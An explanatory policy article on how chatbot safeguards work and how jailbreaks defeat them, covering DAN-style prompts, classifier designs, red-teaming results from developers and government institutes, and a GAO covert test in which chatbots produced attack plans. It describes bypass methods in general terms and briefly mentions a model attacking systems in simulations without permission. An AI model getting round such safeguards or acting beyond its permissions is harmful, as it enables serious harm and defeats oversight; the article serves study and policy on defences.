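# Regulation and oversight of chatbot safeguards, and whether defences against jailbreaks keep pace with deployment

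## What a jailbreak is and how safeguards are overseen

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output the developer meant to block. The term comes up mostly with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) try to keep them from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then developers have built much stronger defences and kept releasing new models, while attackers have found new ways round the defences. Governments, independent testers and courts are now asking whether defences improve as fast as developers release their products to the public.

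### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model does not refuse any requests at first. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The model absorbs a large part of recorded human knowledge, including information that would help someone poison another person. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a far smaller set of examples to turn the model into a usable assistant.

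During fine-tuning, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. If they rate a polite refusal above a recipe for explosives, the model learns to refuse. It still has the knowledge but is less likely to give it out.

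For years OpenAI trained its ChatGPT models to judge each request and then either comply in full or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows a weakness of this approach, using a technical question about igniting firework material put to OpenAI's o3 model in two wordings. The model answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused when it hinted at a bad purpose. With GPT-5, the company began to score the answer instead. During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. The reward is zero for an unsafe answer, however helpful, and low for a bare refusal, so it is highest when the model gives as much help as is safe. In a controlled comparison on roughly 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, this method made models safer on requests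 that have both innocent and harmful uses, and left them about as safe as before on openly malicious ones.

Developers add safeguards around a model to back up its own refusals, a practice called defence in depth. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. Monitoring is slower and reviews past conversations for patterns of misuse. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch the measures they expect a leading developer to use. Repeated suspicious requests would lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a report to the authorities. Monitoring also requires developers to keep records of conversations. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study and close jailbreaks, according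 to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

Access limits restrict who can use a capability. A developer may check identities to stop banned users returning under another name, or reserve the least restricted version of a model for chosen organisations. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a finer-grained system, in which software sorts each answer into a risk category and releases it only to users whose credentials cover that category.

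If three layers of safeguards each missed one dangerous request in ten, for unrelated reasons, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But the reasons are often related. A disguise that fools the model may well fool the classifier too, and then more than one in a thousand would get through.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and plain failures

Jailbreaks vary widely in scope. A narrow jailbreak gets a chatbot to answer one or a few prohibited requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a whole class of them. The best-known early example, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), was universal. Users could attach it to almost any forbidden question they put to ChatGPT, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

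Testers define universal jailbreaks differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a technique as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the technique to turn any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. Two testers could therefore report different numbers of universal jailbreaks for the same chatbot.

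Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) classes a prompt that gets one of these requests through as a minor jailbreak, a milder category that the company has added. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this category, although one of those reports had led the US government to restrict the model.

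Chatbots sometimes give harmful answers without a jailbreak. The user asks directly and the chatbot answers, which *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) attributes to imperfect training. This takes no skill, so the developer cannot blame a cunning attacker. Such failures also need a separate test, because a model can do well on plain requests and badly on disguised ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Within months, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, had devised attacks that succeeded on all 32 prompts taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses).

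An ordinary user can look much like someone attempting a jailbreak. Chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, and Rescorla points out that this gives users a reason to rephrase and plead until they get an answer.

### Why complete robustness looks out of reach

A model or classifier learns an approximate boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, not from a written rule that covers every case. CNAS notes that better data can make the boundary more accurate, but that no model generalises perfectly.

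Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why refusal training leaves gaps. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make those aims conflict. Second, pre-training covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model understands many kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the second reason to explain why a model that resists certain techniques individually may not resist them in combination.

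Wei and colleagues therefore concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they guard. Classifiers may not meet that standard, because they are designed to be smaller than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) showed mathematically that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters on prompts, and in some settings filters on answers, face problems that no efficient computation can solve. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proved, under different assumptions, that a model can still be jailbroken after its developer has trained it to prefer safe behaviour. One of those assumptions is that the model keeps giving meaningful answers, so the proof does not cover a useless chatbot that gives the same reply to everything.

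Both results concern whether a gap exists, and neither measures how much effort it takes to find one. Developers now try to increase that effort. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" and aims to make universal jailbreaks require a lot of resources to produce.

The obvious way to make jailbreaks harder is to block anything that looks at all suspect. This produces false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. Because dangerous requests are rare, false positives can far outnumber correct blocks. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. Anthropic calls the extra requests it blocks a safety margin, and made this margin much larger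 for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy users. The classifier that the company added after the government intervened flags even more routine coding and debugging.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

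1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (*p*), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, after ten attempts and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after a hundred. The attacker reaches an even chance after 69 attempts. Cutting *p* to 0.1% raises that number to about 693, which is a significant obstacle for a person typing prompts by hand but a very small one for an automated script.

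Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, a related attack that uses crafted input to make a model misbehave. If those tries had been independent, the same formula gives each a roughly 7% chance of success. Defences that stopped about 93% of single attempts would therefore have failed about half the time over ten.

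Real attempts are not independent, and the error can go in either direction. Some requests are much harder to unblock than others. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attacks on 159 harmful prompts. The formula fitted each prompt taken alone, but average success over all the prompts usually rose far more slowly, because a small number had tiny chances of success per attempt. Suppose, for example, that half the prompts have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none, so that the average is still 1%. After a hundred attempts on each prompt, the attacker has answers to about 43% of them, compared with the 63% the formula predicts, and further attempts cannot raise the figure above 50%.

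However, attackers learn from failed attempts and improve their odds. Once a universal technique works, later requests may succeed almost every time, so the original 1% figure is no longer useful.

The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent the same unchanged requests to a model many times. The success rate was 100% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when another AI model graded the content, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. Even at the lowest rate, one refusal is poor evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

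Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make from each account. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, one account gives the attacker a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. An attacker who can open new accounts will lose nineteen of them on average before the first success. If identity checks make each replacement a day's work, an attack that would otherwise take an hour or two takes nearly three weeks.

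Clymer and colleagues propose a test that includes the effect of bans. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but the evaluators tell them when they would have been banned and add time to their score. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks. Bans do not protect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a user who runs the model at home has no account to ban.

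### From the first ChatGPT jailbreaks to calls for dialogue

Early jailbreak prompts were public and circulated for months. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that people had shared online and grouped them into families. One family of DAN prompts circulated for 276 days, from January to October 2023, and another, built around a pretend "developer mode", circulated for 280 days. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, near the start of both periods. People evidently thought the prompts were worth sharing, though this does not prove that they still worked on the new model.

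Academic work followed within months. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better protected than GPT-3.5 Turbo and that protection varied by subject. It recommended that OpenAI align its content policy with real-world law and ethical standards, update it regularly and consult specialists. *MasterKey* (2023) recommended stronger training, better moderation and automated stress tests, and noted that companies did not disclose their defences. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic of their preliminary results, withheld their strongest prompts and called for an open dialogue about the limits of existing methods. In early 2024, *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* called for continuing ethical review and for collaboration with everyone committed to the models' security.

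These papers were written mainly for developers and other researchers, and less for policymakers. Governments later began to convene discussions themselves. Singapore held international scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore's aim for the second was to drive investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with AI capabilities.

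### Who oversees safeguards

Developers are still the first to oversee their own products. They red-team their models, pay outsiders who report jailbreaks and publish testing frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks in 2025. Outside test institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), try to break safeguards, often before release. Regulators can give orders, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5. Legislatures decide which duties are legally binding, and so far only a few jurisdictions have turned voluntary practices into law, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the international evidence. Courts usually get involved last, after someone has been harmed, and must determine which of several companies or design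 choices caused the harm.

### Four measures of pace

"Keeping pace" is too vague to test, but it can be broken down into measurable parts: the effort needed to break a safeguard, the time it takes to repair one, the time between releases, and the share of products and harms that good safeguards cover.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model can be measured in hours of work or in money. Clymer and colleagues plot the time red-teamers spend against the number of dangerous requests they get answered, then ask how long a novice with less than $30,000 would persist before giving up. By this measure, a defence has improved if equally skilled and equipped testers take longer to break the next model than the last.

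Repair time is the time between the discovery of a jailbreak and a working fix. The hypothetical developer in the same paper updates its models and classifiers every 24 hours and allows itself a month to bring risk back down. Anthropic announced its new Fable 5 classifier 18 days after the government's order. A quick repair may be limited, though, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which each update addresses attacks that are already known.

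The interval between releases limits how long anyone has to find and fix problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the three models that Wei and colleagues tested, came out within 48 days of one another in the spring of 2023. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the shortage of evidence on how well safeguards work to the speed of development and deployment. If a developer releases a model every sixty days, and each one has a serious jailbreak that takes twenty days to fix, users can exploit a serious jailbreak for a third of the time, even if every repair works.

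Progress at one company can hide how uneven safeguards are across chatbots and languages. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, so an attacker who fails with one chatbot can try another. They tested only safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have put in the most work, and expect a model that is weak there to be weak elsewhere too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have also found chatbots more prone to harmful behaviour in languages that are scarce in their training data, many of them spoken mainly in the Global South.

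## How hard safeguards are to break: developer and UK government tests

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have both measured how much work it takes to jailbreak a well-defended chatbot, and their results appear to conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of its newest defence. A month earlier AISI had reported universal jailbreaks of every system it had tested, including a leading model that took only about seven hours to break. The two organisations used different attackers, gave them different information and counted success differently.

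### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's defence, a set of classifiers whose training is guided by a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what users may and may not get. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but not help with buying, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. The team found that it had to spell out what was allowed too, or the classifiers would block too much.

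Anthropic uses a separate AI model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, to write the training examples. For each rule, the model writes requests, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Outside contractors supply ordinary harmless conversations. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

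In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the prompt and another follows the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier learns from answers labelled as harmful or harmless as a whole. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that estimate passes a set threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check of the whole text.

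The classifiers are designed to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable and detailed answers to nearly all their questions about making such a weapon, because they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. The most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The team presents its own version of this calculation only as an illustration. An attacker who can ask again, or manage with a partial answer, would do better.

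### The 2025 red-teaming programme

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 took an active part. Anthropic described the defence to them and set ten questions about weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. An answer counted if an AI grader with a checklist judged that it had at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. For most of the programme, participants could see which of their answers had passed and try once more.

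Anthropic estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports unlocked all ten questions. Nine unlocked more than six at the half-detail standard. When the team required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report unlocked more than five. One report seemed to succeed completely until the team traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

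Many of the best reports exploited the grader more than the classifiers. They got long or innocently worded technical answers that matched items on the checklist, and Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. The questions also varied in difficulty. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different ten questions could have changed the result noticeably.

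This prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, as it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The team then built a more lenient version, aimed at chemical weapons, that needed less computing power. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Human red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the second version faced only automated attacks, so the paper did not show that a single system could be both practical and robust against human attackers.

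### The January 2026 version

Human red-teamers later broke classifiers of the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, defined as those that got answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and participants said these took an average of 27 hours' work. The design was vulnerable because one classifier checked only prompts and the other only answers, so a harmful exchange could appear harmless when each part was checked separately.

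Attacks of this kind also made the model less capable, so a person who gets past the classifiers this way gets worse scientific help. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. The large difference between the two attacks worried the team, however, because it suggests that someone could find another that reduces performance less.

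The new design has a classifier that judges each answer together with its prompt. This classifier alone needed 50% more computing power than the earlier pair, so the team put a much lighter check in front of it. The check is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates whether an answer is becoming harmful from the millions of internal numbers the model produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced these numbers. It checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier. The system then combines both scores. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two ordinary classifiers did, so a disguised harmful request is less likely to get past both.

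Cunningham and colleagues also changed how they trained the probe. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences, and the older training method pushes a classifier towards a score of 50% on that shared opening. The new method gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless and react when the dangerous part starts. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer.

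The table gives results from the bounty programme for four successive designs, each set against questions about weapons.

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
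| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier (final version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version had the lowest cost and the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks. The 3.5 in the last column is a percentage of the earlier classifiers' cost, not of the whole model's. To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the system alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. The paper compares the resulting 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the year before, but a later build of the 2025 design had already cut refusals to 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

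The gain in robustness is less certain than the reduction in cost. The final version yielded only one serious jailbreak, but it faced 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, far fewer attempts than the 2025 design faced. If serious jailbreaks occur at random at a steady rate, the design just before the final version would have yielded an average of about 1.7 in that many attempts, and one or none about half the time. Even the 2025 design would have got through 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak about a third of the time. The final version's one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, close to the 33-hour average for the design before it.

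According to a footnote in the paper, bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme may therefore have missed universal jailbreaks in the final version too.

### AISI's timings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) sums up two years of work on more than 30 frontier models. The institute's expert red-teamers pose as attackers and test several companies' products, looking for a universal jailbreak that produces answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards. The institute then reports how long an expert needed to find it. By the time of the report, it had found one for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

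The time needed to break safeguards had risen sharply for some models. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first took experts 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack still worked, and it succeeded on 98% of requests. Breaking the second took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack, which succeeded on 89%. AISI links the progress to extra layers of defence and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. The extra layers include Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training of models to reason about safety rules before they answer.

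Protection varied widely between models and between subjects. Among recent frontier models, one developer's took 30 minutes to break on biological misuse and another's took five hours. One model took five hours to break on biological misuse but only 10 minutes on another kind of harmful request. AISI also found malicious requests within supposedly protected subjects that models answered without a jailbreak. Protection varies by subject partly because some subjects are easier to block. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas security professionals ask about software flaws every day, so blocking those questions causes many more false positives.

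AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. Scores on GPQA, its measure of capability, explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness in a public competition to attack AI agents (*R*² = 0.097). The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. More capable models could be easier to attack, for example if they understand a language that the smaller model monitoring them does not.

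In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, Davies (2025) used this unevenness to explain why public evidence on jailbreaks seems contradictory. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while people on social media post other harmful output from the same model. Davies also warned against taking the longer times as a sign that the problem is nearly solved, because whenever developers had made progress, AISI's attackers had developed more sophisticated methods.

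AISI still considers safeguards worthwhile, even though they can be broken. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen fast, so dangerous abilities will probably spread to systems with weak safeguards or none. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can delay this, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

### Results on newer models

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its human experts' later results were mostly in cybersecurity, where models were becoming much more capable. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks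 in which the model acts over many turns.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside red-teamers had attacked the model for OpenAI, and the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they found that the company had verified. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop those attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

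For GPT-5.6, which followed in July 2026, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to an account of the system card by Penligent, a security company. The jailbreaks apparently left the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the attacks that had lowered Claude Opus 4's science score by a third or more. OpenAI reproduced and countered the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to running one chip of its reference type for about 80 years.

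OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports much better results. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On cybersecurity it refused 91.5%, compared with 59%. The gap exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts specifically to break its earlier models, which were bound to score badly. Astra's own scores are more informative, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that attacker's style. These figures are for the model without the classifiers that surround it in the public product.

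OpenAI also tested the model together with its safeguards. Known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, but automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which took into account how much more the model would do under attack and how much skill it lost. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

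AISI has also tested GPT-6 Astra, but the evaluation it published in September 2026 was about attacks the model carried out in simulations without permission, not attempts to jailbreak it.

Anthropic's recent cyber safeguards also rely on classifiers. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with several and added another after the US government restricted the model in June 2026. It kept a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos 5.1 is available only to selected US organisations, but it shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1. AISI can still look for jailbreaks after a release, but users may already be exposed to any it finds.

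### What hours of expert effort can show

Anthropic's 1,736 hours and AISI's seven hours measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the combined time of many people, most of whom presumably began with the same obvious ideas. In the 2025 programme, 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. AISI's figure is the time that practised specialists needed to succeed. A failed search shows only that those attackers needed more time than they had, not how much more.

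Prior access to a system shortens the time needed to break its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with both institutes to find weaknesses. By September 2025, according to eWeek, Anthropic had given government researchers early versions of its safeguards, data from its classifiers and internal security information. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, which OpenAI acknowledges makes jailbreaks easier to discover. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer still.

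But a novice does not have to discover a jailbreak if someone else has published one that works, as was the case for AISI's 10-minute result. Seven hours is therefore the time needed for the first success, and anyone who copies it needs much less until the developer fixes the flaw.

Automation makes human hours harder to interpret. Red-teamers in Anthropic's 2026 test sent an average of 114 queries an hour, or one every half-minute, which suggests that many of them used scripts. Anthropic reports that government testers built a system that improves attacks step by step and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one. With such a tool, an expert might work for an hour while computers work for a week. Computing time is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reported 700,000 GPU-hours of searching for GPT-5.6 and 200,000 for GPT-6 Astra, but the later figure covers only part of the effort,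 and OpenAI's attacking models had become more efficient.

Chance matters as well, since AISI's published comparisons give one time for each model. Suppose that the time to a first jailbreak varies as randomly as the wait for a rare event. For two equally strong systems, the chance that one time is at least *r* times the other is then

2 / (1 + *r*)

Luck alone would produce a twofold difference two times in three, and a tenfold difference, such as the one between the two developers, nearly one time in five. It would produce a 40-fold difference only about one time in 20. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but we could learn nothing from a difference between six hours and seven.

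The two figures also cover different subjects, with the seven hours coming from biological misuse and the six from cybersecurity. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) define success differently. Anthropic required half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer on every question, while AISI requires accuracy close to that of such a model. AISI adds that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it. In November 2026 AISI published a warning about AI monitors after finding that the choice of attack strategy in a test can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

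The 40-fold comparison avoids most of these problems because the same institute attacked both models on the same kind of request. Its testers gained experience between the two tests, which should have made the second one faster, so the true improvement may be larger. But AISI chose the pair to illustrate progress in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The result is good evidence that a determined company can make universal jailbreaks much harder to find within six months, though it is limited evidence about chatbots in general. Davies calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

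### From test results to a judgement of risk

In February 2025 AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under them, a developer should first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. It should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient and plan how to keep checking them after release. Finally, it should justify its conclusion that the evidence and plan are good enough. Setting the requirements at the start makes it harder for a developer to run tests first and then declare the results acceptable.

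Three months later AISI published an example of such a justification, a safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low. It measures how long its red-teamers need to get past the safeguards, then enters that time into a mathematical model of capability gain to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would cause. The developer repeats the measurement while the assistant is in use so that it can react when the estimated risk rises.

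A simplified example shows why the repetition matters. Suppose that 100 people a year want to build a weapon with a chatbot's help, and that five of them would succeed if it answered everything. A safeguard that takes 50 hours to break deters nine in ten of those who would succeed, which leaves an average of 0.5 successes a year. If someone then posts a universal jailbreak online that anyone can use for a month, the rate returns to five a year for that month, and the year's total rises to about 0.88. If the developer blocks the jailbreak within a day, the total is about 0.51, although the initial test would have measured 50 hours in both cases.

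The numbers in such a model are hard to estimate, particularly how many people would try and how soon they would give up. Even so, a developer that states them gives outsiders specific estimates to dispute, which a report of hours alone does not. The argument also depends on testing the version the public will use, which AISI could not do for the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

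## Outside tests of consumer chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Anyone with an account can test the version of a chatbot that the public uses. Such a test covers the whole product, including its filters and account monitoring, and the company cannot prepare for it if the testers don't announce it. Two organisations tested popular chatbots this way and published their results in 2026: the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit that worked with the broadcaster CNN. Cisco, a network equipment and security company, instead tested 15 of the underlying models directly. All three got harmful answers from the leading developers' systems. Their success rates range from 2% to 100%, but these rates measure different things.

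### GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to look into malicious uses of AI. The office completed its report on 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators and outside experts chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO then randomly assigned the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok) to the scenarios, two to each. It published the results under the letters A to D without saying which letter stood for which company.

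GAO paired platforms with scenarios at random, so it could not choose the scenario each platform was likely to handle worst. But each platform faced only one scenario, so the test cannot show how it would have handled the other. Readers also cannot rank the companies because the names are hidden.

The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) describes the investigators' method in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. They opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from academic studies, a US standards agency and a research non-profit, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, adapting each request to the previous answer. They started with free accounts and later paid for three services to get higher usage limits. They had decided in advance to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information,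 or after 24 working hours without any.

Every platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. The plans included methods, specific targets and, in some cases, a date and time. Each platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO bypassed them with what it called common techniques.

Some of the reactions came too late to stop an attack. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault.

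The 12-hour limit reflects what professional investigators can do. They hid their identities from the companies but still had their professional knowledge, and GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The limit also measures something different from the seven hours that AISI's experts needed for their hardest model, because AISI was looking for a universal jailbreak, while GAO needed a single usable plan.

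### How GAO checked the plans

A chatbot can produce a confident-sounding plan that would not work, so GAO's investigators checked whether the answers were realistic. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also found and photographed suggested materials, checked whether buying them would alert the authorities, and visited some of the suggested sites. They did not build anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step.

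GAO judged a plan viable if a person would probably be able to carry it out. A viable plan could still fail because of the police, the weather or other things outside the attacker's control. Lisa Mascaro of the Associated Press reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) that the checks turned up roads that one platform had put in the wrong place and, at another site, high walls that would have made the targets difficult to see. GAO still considered all four plans viable. An attacker who visited the site would presumably have noticed and corrected the same mistakes.

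In the summary on its website, GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new". It says the danger is speed, because the platforms assembled scattered information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Speed matters if most would-be attackers would otherwise give up during those weeks, but GAO did not measure how long the work would have taken without a chatbot.

### What the companies replied

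The four companies answered in letters that GAO printed with its report. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It wrote that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI said that it worked to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

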